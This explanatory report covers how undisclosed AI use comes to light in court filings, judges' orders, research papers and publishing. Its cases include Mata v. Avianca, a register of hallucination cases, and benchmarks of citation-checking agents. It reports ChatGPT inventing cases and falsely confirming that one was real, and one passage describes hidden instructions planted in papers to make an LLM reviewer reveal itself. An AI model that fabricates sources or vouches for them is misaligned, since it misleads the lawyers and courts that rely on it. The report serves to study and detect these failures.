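# How undisclosed AI use is discovered in courts, science and publishing

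## What counts as undisclosed AI use and what traces it leaves

Undisclosed AI use means using artificial intelligence in a piece of work without saying so, whether or not a rule required disclosure. The AI is almost always a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produces text from a prompt. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have suspected undisclosed AI use in court filings, judges' orders, research papers, peer reviews and novels.

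In 2024, a journal published an article on lithium metal batteries whose introduction began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Glynn (2024), in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, infers that the authors asked a chatbot for an introduction and pasted in the whole reply. The journal later retracted the article.

Undisclosed AI use includes more than misconduct, and it is not always clear which tools count. Rule-makers mostly exclude tools that do not generate substantive content. In its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), England's Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, proposed that spell checking and transcription need no declaration. The practice note *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (Preston, 2025), for the Land and Environment Court of New South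 Wales, exempts the same tools, along with translation software, ordinary search engines and dedicated legal research databases. It is harder to tell what counts when a judge orders lawyers to declare any "use of AI". As UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* points out, legal databases have used AI to rank search results for decades, so a lawyer may be using it without knowing.

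### Forbidden, declarable, or never asked about

Some rules forbid AI use in certain documents. The New South Wales Supreme Court's *Practice Note SC Gen 23* (2025), published in the NSW Government Gazette, bars generative AI from producing the content of affidavits, witness statements and character references, which should reflect a person's own knowledge. The Local Court's *Practice Note* (2026) adopted the same rules from 12 January 2026. Preston's version also requires witnesses to state in the document that generative AI did not generate its content, so a witness who breaks the ban and signs anyway also makes a false statement.

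Other rules allow AI use but require a declaration. In the Eastern District of Texas, Magistrate Judge John D. Love requires a certificate with every filing, stating whether the party used generative AI and, if so, which tool and how. According to Sidley's *Current AI Usage Rules in the Most Popular Patent Infringement Case Venues* (2026), the law firm's survey of eight US venues, the court treats a filing without a certificate as a promise that AI prepared none of it.

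Sidley found no AI disclosure rule in the federal court in Delaware as of September 2026, so a lawyer there would not break a disclosure rule by drafting with an LLM without saying so. The lawyer would still be responsible for any mistakes in the result.

Whether undisclosed AI use breaks a rule can change within months. The Jax Daily Record's *Courts have their eyes on artificial intelligence* reported that circuit courts in Miami-Dade and Broward counties began to require disclosure of AI use in January 2026. On 28 May, the Supreme Court of Florida (2026), in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings*, told the state's lower courts to stop requiring it from 15 June. A Miami lawyer who used ChatGPT on a motion without disclosing it would have broken a court order in March, but no rule in July if every authority in the motion was real.

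### The rules in courts, journals and publishing

US lawyers had to check their filings long before LLMs existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a filing vouches for it, and Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Chicago reads that signature as a promise that a person has read every cited authority and confirmed that it exists. Some courts have added AI rules to this duty, but the rules vary. Of the eight venues in Sidley's survey, only the Eastern District of Texas has a rule for the whole district. Since December 2025, that rule has required everyone, including people who represent themselves ("pro se" litigants), to verify whatever AI helped to write. In the Central District of California, the requirements depend on the judge. Seven judges there require a separate declaration from anyone who used generative AI, and one of them, Kenly Kiya Kato, adds a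 $500 sanction for each violation. Bans are rare. The tracker *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, lists 5 US entries that prohibit AI, 145 that require disclosure or verification and 357 that only suggest caution.

The Supreme Court of Florida replaced disclosure of AI use with a rule that anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Sanctions for a breach can go as far as dismissal of the case. England may require disclosure for only some documents. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), the Civil Justice Council's final report of October 2026 recommends no declaration for documents that a named lawyer takes responsibility for. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance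 of their evidence, and expert witnesses would make a similar declaration. A rule committee still has to turn these recommendations into a practice direction. Under a rule like Florida's, an accurate brief written by an LLM is lawful without disclosure, and the use of an LLM comes to light only when a brief contains a mistake.

In scientific publishing, the norm is to disclose AI use itself. Glynn lists more than a dozen publishers and editors' bodies that require authors to declare AI use in the published article. Nearly all of them also refuse to accept an AI system as an author, since software cannot answer for what it produces. In medicine, the current text is a section called *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, the ICMJE (2026), added to its recommendations in January 2026. It says that authors, reviewers and editors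 should all disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. However, RheumNow, a rheumatology news site, reports that the medical journal JAMA made disclosure mandatory after very few authors disclosed AI use, and that some kept quiet because they feared a biased review. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, made desk rejection the penalty for extensive undisclosed LLM use, meaning that the organisers reject the paper without completing peer review.

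Trade publishers' rules are vaguer. When Publishers Weekly asked the five largest US houses in 2026 how they were adapting to AI-assisted authorship, only Penguin Random House replied. Its contracts require "original" work, which leaves unclear whether a human manuscript polished by a chatbot qualifies, and the company has trained editors to discuss and agree on limits with each author. In its guidance for authors, Hachette separates "operational" uses of AI, which it allows itself, from "creative" ones, but concedes that the line is hard to draw. Literary prizes set their own entry conditions, so whether an entrant has broken a rule depends on each prize's wording.

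### Why an LLM produces citations that do not exist

An invented, or hallucinated, citation refers to a case, paper or book that does not exist. Invented citations result from how developers train LLMs, which first learn to predict the next word across a huge body of text. OpenAI explains in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that mistakes in spelling and matching parentheses disappear as models grow, because both follow consistent patterns. Rare, arbitrary facts, such as a particular person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model has no basis for predicting them.

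A citation combines a regular form with arbitrary details. The form is easy to predict: surnames common in the field, a plausible journal name, a year, a volume and a page range. But which people wrote which paper in which volume is an arbitrary fact, and for most papers and court judgments it is rarely mentioned. The model therefore gets the form right and fills it with likely-looking details, so an invented citation looks as convincing as a real one.

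Later training could teach a model to leave the gap blank instead of guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's explanation, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because of the way developers grade them. Most tests count only right answers, so a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does. In OpenAI's example from a test of factual questions, the older model o4-mini scores higher than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini if only right answers count. The older model got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. The newer one got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined 52 percent.

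Newer models invent fewer references, but still many when they work without search. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web access. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4 percent named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3 percent. One of the newest, Claude Opus 4.8, declined about half the requests, and 21.3 percent of the references it did give were invented. Search helps but does not eliminate hallucinations. The UNC Law Library, in *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), cites research that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer.

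Some bad references mix real and invented details, which matters for the existence check, meaning a search to confirm that a cited source, quotation or person is real. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes real authors' names on fictitious titles. Topaz and colleagues also found real papers with false author lists. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the author list was right only 51.7 percent of the time. In the wrong lists, typically the first author was correct and the rest were made up. A checker who searches only for the title will not catch these errors.

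### Five kinds of trace

A trace is any feature of a work or its records from which someone can infer AI use. Of the five kinds below, some are evidence that a person used an LLM, some are evidence that the work is wrong, and a few are both.

The best-known trace is a citation to a source that does not exist, such as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a judgment that lawyers cited in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* but no court ever issued. Such a citation is an error whether or not AI produced it. Several in one document are strong evidence of AI use, but a single one is weaker evidence because people garbled references before LLMs existed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The share they could not match to any known work was small and steady until late 2022, then rose sharply from 2023.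 They attribute only the excess over the old level to LLMs, an estimated 146,932 references in 2025, and do not label any single reference as invented. Fake quotations from real cases are weaker evidence of AI use than nonexistent sources, and misstated holdings are weaker still, because lawyers have always been able to misread cases without AI.

Leftover chatbot text in a medical paper, such as "As of my last knowledge update", shows that someone pasted in a chatbot's output and that nobody read the passage carefully afterwards. It does not show that the passage is false. Glynn still calls every case in the collection "suspected" use, and leaves out any phrase that its context explains.

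Style is the weakest of the five traces. Readers complained for months about the prose of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* before Hachette withdrew it. Ballard has said the writing was original and that a friend who edited the book used AI without Ballard's knowledge. Flat or formulaic prose is not an error, and people write it too. Text detectors, programs that estimate from wording alone whether an LLM wrote a text, have the same weakness. ICLR uses them only to pick out papers for a closer look, and acts only when a senior reviewer finds concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references.

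Some traces are deliberately elicited with hidden instructions. A conference might add a line to a submitted paper, invisible to human readers, that tells any LLM to include a particular phrase in its review. If the phrase appears, an LLM almost certainly processed the paper. The review may still be accurate, and the phrase alone does not show how much of it the reviewer wrote. A review without the phrase may also have involved an LLM, because a model can ignore the instruction and a careful reviewer can delete the phrase.

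The last kind of trace is a record of how someone made the work. These records are drafts, file timestamps, saved prompts and admissions. Some courts now require them. Two judges in the Northern District of California make lawyers keep every prompt they give a generative AI tool, and Preston's practice note requires an expert who has permission to use AI to annex a record of the prompts. Such records are the most direct evidence of use, and an admission usually settles whether AI was used, at least for the use admitted. They rarely show whether the content is right. They can also help a person who used no AI and otherwise has little evidence to offer in defence. The publishing researcher Rachel Noorda asked in Publishers Weekly how such authors will prove the "humanness" of their writing, and a dated series of drafts is probably the best proof available.

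### Five dates

Cases of undisclosed use unfold over days in some instances and years in others. Comparing them takes five dates:

- release: the day the author files, submits or publishes the work;
- first suspicion: the earliest day on which, as far as the record goes, someone doubted it;
- public allegation: the day someone states in public that AI had a part in this particular work;
- official finding: the day a court, journal, conference or other body with authority over the work rules on the matter;
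- remedy: the day something happens as a result, such as a fine, a retraction or a withdrawal from sale.

Discovery lag is defined only for discovered cases, as the time from release to the first public, specific allegation. It ends at the allegation rather than the first suspicion because people seldom record when their private doubts began.

Many cases lack one or more of the dates, or have them out of order. A publisher can withdraw a book with no official finding, as Hachette did. A journal can make a silent correction, with no notice, so nobody can date it. Even a notice does not guarantee that the text was fixed. Glynn found that the medical paper with the "knowledge update" phrase had received an erratum, but the phrase stayed in the published article. Many cases stop at the public allegation, and the use of AI then remains a suspicion, however many people share it, until the author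 admits it or a body with authority finds it.

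## Invented citations in court filings since Mata v. Avianca

Every court filing is dated, and a judge who punishes a lawyer usually explains why in writing. The best-known case of invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim in the federal court in Manhattan. In a sanctions opinion of 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel described what the lawyers did almost day by day.

### Mata v. Avianca

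Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. On 13 January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that covers such injuries. Mata's lawyers needed legal authority to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the treaty's two-year time limit.

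Steven Schwartz did the research. He had only practised in New York's state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and took for a kind of search engine. His first prompt told it to argue that bankruptcy suspends the time limit. The reply supported the argument in general terms but cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for case law, specific holdings and "more cases", and ChatGPT made them up.

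The firm filed the brief on 1 March 2023. Schwartz was not admitted to that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases.

Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March that they had been "unable to locate most of the case law", and listed seven decisions they could not find. The passages Castel quotes do not suggest that anyone had used AI. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it, and Schwartz did not tell him what was in it. At some point Schwartz had searched for one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it. He later testified that he supposed ChatGPT had found it somewhere, and that it might be unpublished. But the citation was to the Federal Reporter, the printed series of federal appeals decisions, so the case could not have been unpublished.

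The court also searched for the cases and could not find several of them. On 11 April Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies of eight decisions by 18 April, and on 12 April he added a ninth. LoDuca got an extension to 25 April by writing that he was on vacation. Schwartz was the one who was away, and Castel found that LoDuca knew the statement was false.

On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit, drafted by Schwartz, with text for all but one of the nine cases. ChatGPT had invented six of these texts. They looked like judgments, with docket numbers and the names of real judges, but reading them showed that they were fake. *Varghese* starts as a claim over one man's death, turns into another man's complaint that an airline denied him boarding in Bangkok, and breaks off without a conclusion. A second fake cites itself as precedent. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese*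 confirmed that no party named Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. The case's docket number belonged to an immigrant's case against the Attorney General, and its page in the Federal Reporter belonged to a different court's decision.

On 4 May Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why the court should not sanction him. Schwartz first admitted using ChatGPT in an affidavit of 25 May, in which he said that it had only supplemented his research. He attached screenshots showing that he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and that ChatGPT had said yes. The next day Castel extended the proceedings to Schwartz and the firm. Under questioning at a hearing on 8 June, Schwartz conceded that ChatGPT had not supplemented his research, because he had done almost no other research.

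In his opinion of 22 June, Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each real judge whom the fake opinions named as an author. He wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. A court that imposes sanctions on its own initiative has to find bad faith, and Castel based that finding against Schwartz entirely on what Schwartz did after Avianca's warning. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had come clean in March or April.

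Avianca's lawyers questioned the cited cases 14 days after the filing. The opinion records no mention of AI until Schwartz admitted using it, 85 days after the filing, and the official finding came on day 113. Most of the 85-day discovery lag in *Mata* reflects how long Mata's lawyers delayed admitting the AI use. Avianca's lawyers could show that the cases did not exist by searching for them, without knowing where they came from.

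Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his opinion with a watermark warning against citing it. According to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of US law, took in the full text of the fake decision along with the opinion. Both turned the fake decision's citations into links, some of which led to other fake cases. Within a few days both had replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, as an example of the danger.

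### A faster discovery at Sullivan & Cromwell

Three years later Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known firms, made a similar mistake. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a Cambodian conglomerate. Boies Schiller Flexner, a law firm on the other side, noticed false citations and told Sullivan & Cromwell. According to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026), the partner in charge, Andrew Dietderich, learned of the problem on Thursday 16 April. He rang Boies Schiller on Friday to apologise, Insurance Journal (2026) reported, and on Saturday he wrote to the judge and admitted that the errors included AI hallucinations.

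Opposing lawyers identified the false citations within 14 days in *Mata* and within seven in Dietderich's case. Schwartz then took another 71 days to admit the cause, and Dietderich took two. Later courts have also considered how readily lawyers admitted what went wrong. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes a federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and said it would probably have been more lenient had she been "more forthcoming". In an Oregon case, a judge found that lawyers had covered up the problem by deleting fake cases but keeping the legal claims that relied on them. The penalties and fee awards in that case exceeded $110,000.

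Sullivan & Cromwell already had compulsory training on AI hallucinations and a manual that told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to Wilbur (2026), *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*. Somebody ignored the AI policy, and the firm's ordinary citation check also missed the errors. In the firm's letter to the court, Dietderich did not say which tool the drafters had used. It is also unclear how many of the errors came from AI. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* counts 42 inaccuracies, but Above the Law's list of about 40 corrections covers several documents and includes formatting mistakes. The firm attributed some of the errors to people.

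### Charlotin's register

Most of what is known about how often such cases occur comes from a list kept by Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. He started it in April 2025, when he was preparing to teach the limits of LLMs and found little data on hallucinations. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

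Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is generally not enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions where someone alleged AI use and the court did not confirm it, which he calls a judgment call. The list leaves out fake citations that no court wrote about, and it covers the United States best because American court records are easier to get.

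An entry means that a court found or strongly hinted that the material was invented, but the court may have been much less sure that AI was involved. In May 2023, for example, an appeal court in Western Australia held that authorities cited by a man representing himself were fictitious, and said only that he might have had help from a program such as ChatGPT. That decision came out six weeks before the opinion in *Mata*, the first famous case. The earliest entry is from April 2023, when a Brazilian electoral court fined a lawyer over a filing that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

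An entry in the register also doesn't mean that a lawyer was punished. In the register's data file as of 10 October 2026, Vaquill AI counted 587 US entries involving lawyers. Of these, 116 were marked as including a professional sanction and 158 had a sum of money attached, with a median of $3,000. The rest include warnings and orders to explain.

The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in 12 countries in Charlotin's register in spring 2025. The total rose to 1,455 on 17 May 2026, 2,184 on 10 October and 2,334 by 23 November. Part of the early growth came from Charlotin adding older decisions, so the yearly count of US entries involving lawyers is a better guide. It was 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. A separate British list by the barrister Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*,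 reached 100 in late October, although it mixes suspected and confirmed cases.

The number of cases seems to have started falling in 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at around 200. The latest figures in such a list are always too low because some decisions take months to surface, but late additions would have to be large to reverse a fall of this size.

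Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases "all things considered". A Princeton study, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), gives some reason for doubt. It tested eight successive default ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting tasks and looked up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. About 25 percent of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The figure was 1.23 percent for the best model of mid-2024, but 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

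The experiment ends with 2025, so Charlotin could be right about the models of 2026. Two other explanations would also fit the falling counts. As the problem becomes routine, judges may deal with it in a sentence, which keeps the decision out of the register. Or briefs may be citing fewer invented cases and misdescribing more real ones, which fewer people notice.

### Who gets caught

In October 2026, 885 of the 1,492 US entries in the register, or 59 percent, involved self-represented litigants. The UNC Law Library had found about the same share in June. Liu and colleagues point to two reasons that courts give. People without lawyers often do not know that a chatbot can invent a case, and they rarely have access to a commercial database in which to look one up. The 59 percent is a share of those caught, so it does not show whether self-represented people make the mistake more often than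 lawyers. Answering that would require knowing how many filings each group prepares with AI.

The same limit applies to the most detailed study of the lawyers. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn downloaded the register on 9 October 2025 and kept the US cases that involved lawyers or paralegals, which came to 114 after some cleaning. The court orders ran from June 2023 to 7 October 2025. In each case the opponent or the court had at least suspected that AI caused the errors, so AI use was not proven in some of them. Pfefferkorn read the orders to see which side had filed the material and looked up the size of each law firm, sometimes guessing that a lawyer worked alone.

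The 114 cases involved 129 firms and public offices, since some cases involved more than one firm. Of the 129, 65 (50.4 percent) were lawyers working alone, 51 (39.5 percent) were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two were firms with more than a thousand lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers filed the material in 64 cases and defendants' lawyers in 35. The other 15 were bankruptcy, family and other matters that do not divide that way. Five lawyers appeared more than once, including a family lawyer with four cases in 30 days.

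The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT or a product built on it was involved in 18 of these, and AI tools from Westlaw, which lawyers pay for because it holds real cases, in six. A year later, Vaquill AI found a named tool in only 117 of its 587 lawyer entries, and in about half of those it was ChatGPT or another GPT model.

Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical case is a small practice using ChatGPT on the plaintiff's side, which is an accurate description of the register in 2025. It is harder to say whether small firms are more careless. Solo lawyers have nobody to check their work, which would make errors more common, and Pfefferkorn notes how stretched many of them are. But a large firm can also correct its own brief within days, with a partner's apology. This gives the judge less reason to write a decision, and the register only lists cases that have one.

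### Who notices

The register does not record who spotted the error. Pfefferkorn's sample includes both cases that opposing lawyers raised and cases that courts found themselves, but does not give the number of each. The best available substitute is a small hand sample of nine cases in which an order or a press account describes how the matter came up. Opposing or other parties' lawyers noticed first in five, judges in two and the filing lawyer in one, and the record is unclear in the ninth. Most of the nine are from New York and several became news because they were unusual, so the sample is better evidence of the ways errors are discovered than of how common each way is.

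*Mata* and the Sullivan & Cromwell motion are two of the five cases. In a third, according to Law360's *Combs Accuser's Atty Avoids Jail For Overdue AI Fine*, a defence lawyer wrote in a footnote only that counsel could not locate a case with the citation given. The judge took the lawyers aside at oral argument to find out whether it was a typing error or an AI fabrication, and the lawyer who had filed it later admitted that an AI tool had produced it. In a fourth case, before Justice Cohen in New York, the other side asked for sanctions over one invented citation and the invented quotations that accompanied it. The brief opposing that request contained several more invented citations.

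*Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which a co-defendant's lawyer noticed false citations and, as a courtesy, wrote privately to Affable's lawyer, listing them and asking for a correction. This delayed their exposure. Nothing happened, so the co-defendant's lawyer wrote to the judge. Even after orders to explain, Affable's lawyer filed more AI-generated material.

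Sometimes the lawyer who filed the false citations is the first to discover them. A Colorado lawyer realised before a hearing in 2023 that his citations were false, did not tell the court, and then blamed an intern. The state suspended him. Such cases come to light only if somebody else notices too, so nobody knows how often lawyers find the mistake, say nothing and are never caught.

A judge who issues an order unprompted did not necessarily find the problem. In *Mata*, Castel issued the orders to explain on his own initiative, but Avianca's lawyers had raised the matter seven weeks before the first one. In the ninth case, *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.*, Justice Kevins (2026) also acted on the court's own motion, which does not by itself show who looked up the citations.

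Opposing lawyers sometimes miss invented citations that they should have caught. In the New York appeal *Landberg v. City of New York*, the plaintiff had tripped on a loose sidewalk brick and sued the city and the owner of the adjacent building. At the hearing on 20 May 2026, two appeal judges spent more than 20 minutes on the plaintiff's brief, which 404 Media described as likely to contain AI-fabricated citations, and then criticized the opposing lawyers. One judge told a lawyer who had answered the brief that anyone who had read the cases would have seen the problem, and that "it was your responsibility also to alert the court" (quoted in UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*). The court issued a separate decision on the brief on 23 June. *Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys' Faulty Reliance* (Flanagan, 2026) lists that decision among rulings on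 the misuse of generative AI.

The defendants' lawyers may have said nothing because they had not read every authority cited. Their clients had already won in the lower court and went on to win the appeal. A lawyer with the stronger case can answer an argument without checking each authority behind it, and the client may not want to pay for the extra hours.

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the lawyer Tom Withers claimed that the Mississippi city owed him legal fees. Judge Sharion Aycock found material invented by AI in both parties' briefs and removed all four lawyers from the case on 8 June 2026, as ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports. The fines totaled $8,000, and Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026) adds that Aycock barred two of the lawyers from the district for two years. She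 also cancelled the trial, 404 Media reported.

The other two lawyers were local counsel who had signed the work of out-of-state colleagues. Plagiarism Today's *Judge Sanctions Both Sides for AI Usage* (2026) reports that they testified they had not used AI and had not checked what their colleagues wrote. LoDuca had also signed a colleague's work without checking it in *Mata*. In both cases, the signature failed to add the second reader it is supposed to provide.

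An opponent's lawyer will catch an invented citation only if they are competent and motivated enough to read the cases the other side cites. When one side has no lawyer, or both have relied on a chatbot, the judge and the judge's clerks have to check the citations. If they miss an invented one, it can end up in the judge's own order.

### Checking citations automatically

Software could do some of this work, and Liu and colleagues built a test to see how well. To start from clean material, they collected 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They cut the briefs into excerpts, sampled 1,000 and planted errors in half of those. They also added 300 statements by older LLMs about what real cases had decided, and checked each by hand; most of the statements were wrong. The full set had 4,499 citations, and 1,107 of them contained one of five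 types of error.

They then gave 390 of the 1,300 items to AI agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US decisions run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. An agent could take up to 30 steps on each excerpt and had to list every passage it believed was wrong. Recall is the share of the planted errors an agent found, and precision is the share of its flags that were right. Here are the results for the agent with the highest recall, built on OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, and the one with the highest precision, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running the newer Opus 4.8.

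| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Recall: name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Recall: altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Recall: misstated content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Recall: wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Recall: all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 score | 55.0% | 68.8% |

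The perfect score for cases that do not exist is a little flattering, because the researchers made those fakes by combining random numbers with series of law reports that do not exist. ChatGPT gave *Varghese* a real series and a page in the middle of another case. That kind of fake is closer to the second row, where GPT-5 also missed nothing. Results for page numbers were poor because free databases often lack the page breaks of the printed reports.

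The paper's summary gives GPT-5's recall (0.844) and F1 score (0.55) but not its precision, which can be calculated from them. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), F1 = 2PR / (P + R), so P = F1 × R / (2R − F1). For GPT-5 that is 0.55 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.55), or about 0.41. This agrees with the 40.8 percent in the full results and means that roughly three of every five flags were false alarms.

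In a real court the proportion would be worse, because precision depends on how many bad citations there are to find. Take 1,000 citations with the same mix as the full test set. About 246 are bad, and the agent finds 208 of them. If 208 is 40.8 percent of its flags, there must be about 301 false ones, spread over 754 sound citations. That means it wrongly flags about 40 percent of the sound ones. Suppose that this rate and the recall stay the same while the bad citations become rarer:

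| Bad citations per 1,000 | Found | Sound citations wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 246, as in the test | 208 | 301 | 41% |
| 66, about the rate for GPT-5.1's own drafts | 56 | 373 | 13% |
| 10 | 8 | 396 | 2% |

The calculation is rough. It treats each flag as one citation, although an agent can flag a quotation and a page number separately, and it assumes that the small test portion had the same mix as the whole set. Whatever the details, precision falls as bad citations become rarer, because there are fewer correct flags and more sound citations that can set off a false alarm. Claude Code would do better, but the same calculation gives it a precision of only about 9 percent when one citation in 100 is bad. A clerk who used either tool on ordinary briefs would spend most of the time checking false alarms.

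Even a simple check of whether a citation exists can flag mostly sound citations when the database is incomplete. The Princeton researchers extracted 27,949 distinct citations from their pre-ChatGPT briefs and could not find 2,854 of them, about one in ten, on CourtListener, a free database. Most of these used the private numbering of Westlaw or Lexis. If one citation in 100 were invented, about 111 in every 1,000 would be missing from CourtListener, and only ten of those would be fakes. When agents were given 132 sound citations that were missing from CourtListener, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent as false. GPT-5 flagged 25 percent, because it more often went on to look elsewhere.

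A person with a Westlaw subscription can do most of the work of checking a suspect citation in minutes, but a self-represented litigant usually cannot. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the free checking tools that the Free Law Project offers to anyone. These tools are most useful when the citation is to a printed series, as it was in *Varghese*, because finding a different case on the cited page shows that the citation is wrong.

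## Invented material in judges' own orders

Invented material can get into a court order when someone in the judge's office uses an LLM to draft the order, or when the judge signs a text that one party's lawyer wrote. In two federal cases in July 2025, one in Mississippi and one in New Jersey, the judge's staff had used an LLM.

### Judge Wingate's restraining order

In June 2025 teachers, students, parents and organizations sued Mississippi officials over House Bill 1193, a new state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools and colleges. The case, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, went to Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Jackson. On 20 July he granted a temporary restraining order that stopped the state from enforcing the law until he could hear fuller argument.

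An appeals court later listed basic errors about the case in Wingate's order, which Robinson (2026) describes in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*. Wingate named as plaintiffs 11 people and organizations that had never joined the case, and as defendants two officials whom nobody had sued in those roles. He wrote, without evidence, that the law had already led three institutions to cancel DEI programs. He attributed four phrases to the statute, including "critical race theory", that are not in it. He also relied on sworn declarations from four people who, the appeals court wrote, "may not even exist". According to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, the supposed plaintiffs included the Mississippi Library Association and a student union at Jackson State University.

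Corder (2025) reported in *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi's anti-DEI law* that lawyers on both sides noticed something was wrong. They didn't need a legal database to see it, because the parties knew who they were and what evidence they had filed. On 22 July the state's lawyers consulted the plaintiffs and then asked the court to clarify or correct the order. The plaintiffs, who had won, did not object.

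The next day Wingate's court replaced the order with a corrected version and removed the original from the public docket, the official list of documents in a case. The new version had a filing stamp of 20 July but a signature dated 22 July, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*. On 28 July the state asked the court to put both versions on the docket, for the sake of its "accuracy and completeness", according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. It also asked how the errors had happened. Wingate refused both requests on 1 August. Ropes & Gray's tracker quotes his ruling, which called the errors "clerical" and said that a court need not "preserve superseded orders containing clerical errors once corrected".

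Mississippi Today had already reported on 28 July, eight days after the order, that some lawyers who had read it suspected AI (Vance and Bose, 2025, *AI ruling?*). Wingate did not respond to the reporters' repeated questions. Christina Frohock, a law professor in Miami who studies AI errors in court, was reluctant to blame AI without more evidence when they consulted her.

### How a nonexistent case stayed in the corrected order

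The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. Vance and Bose searched for it and concluded that either the case did not exist or the citation was wrong. Two days later The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, published the full citation (volume 503, page 422 of the Federal Reporter, second series) and noted that there seemed to be no such case under that name or at that page.

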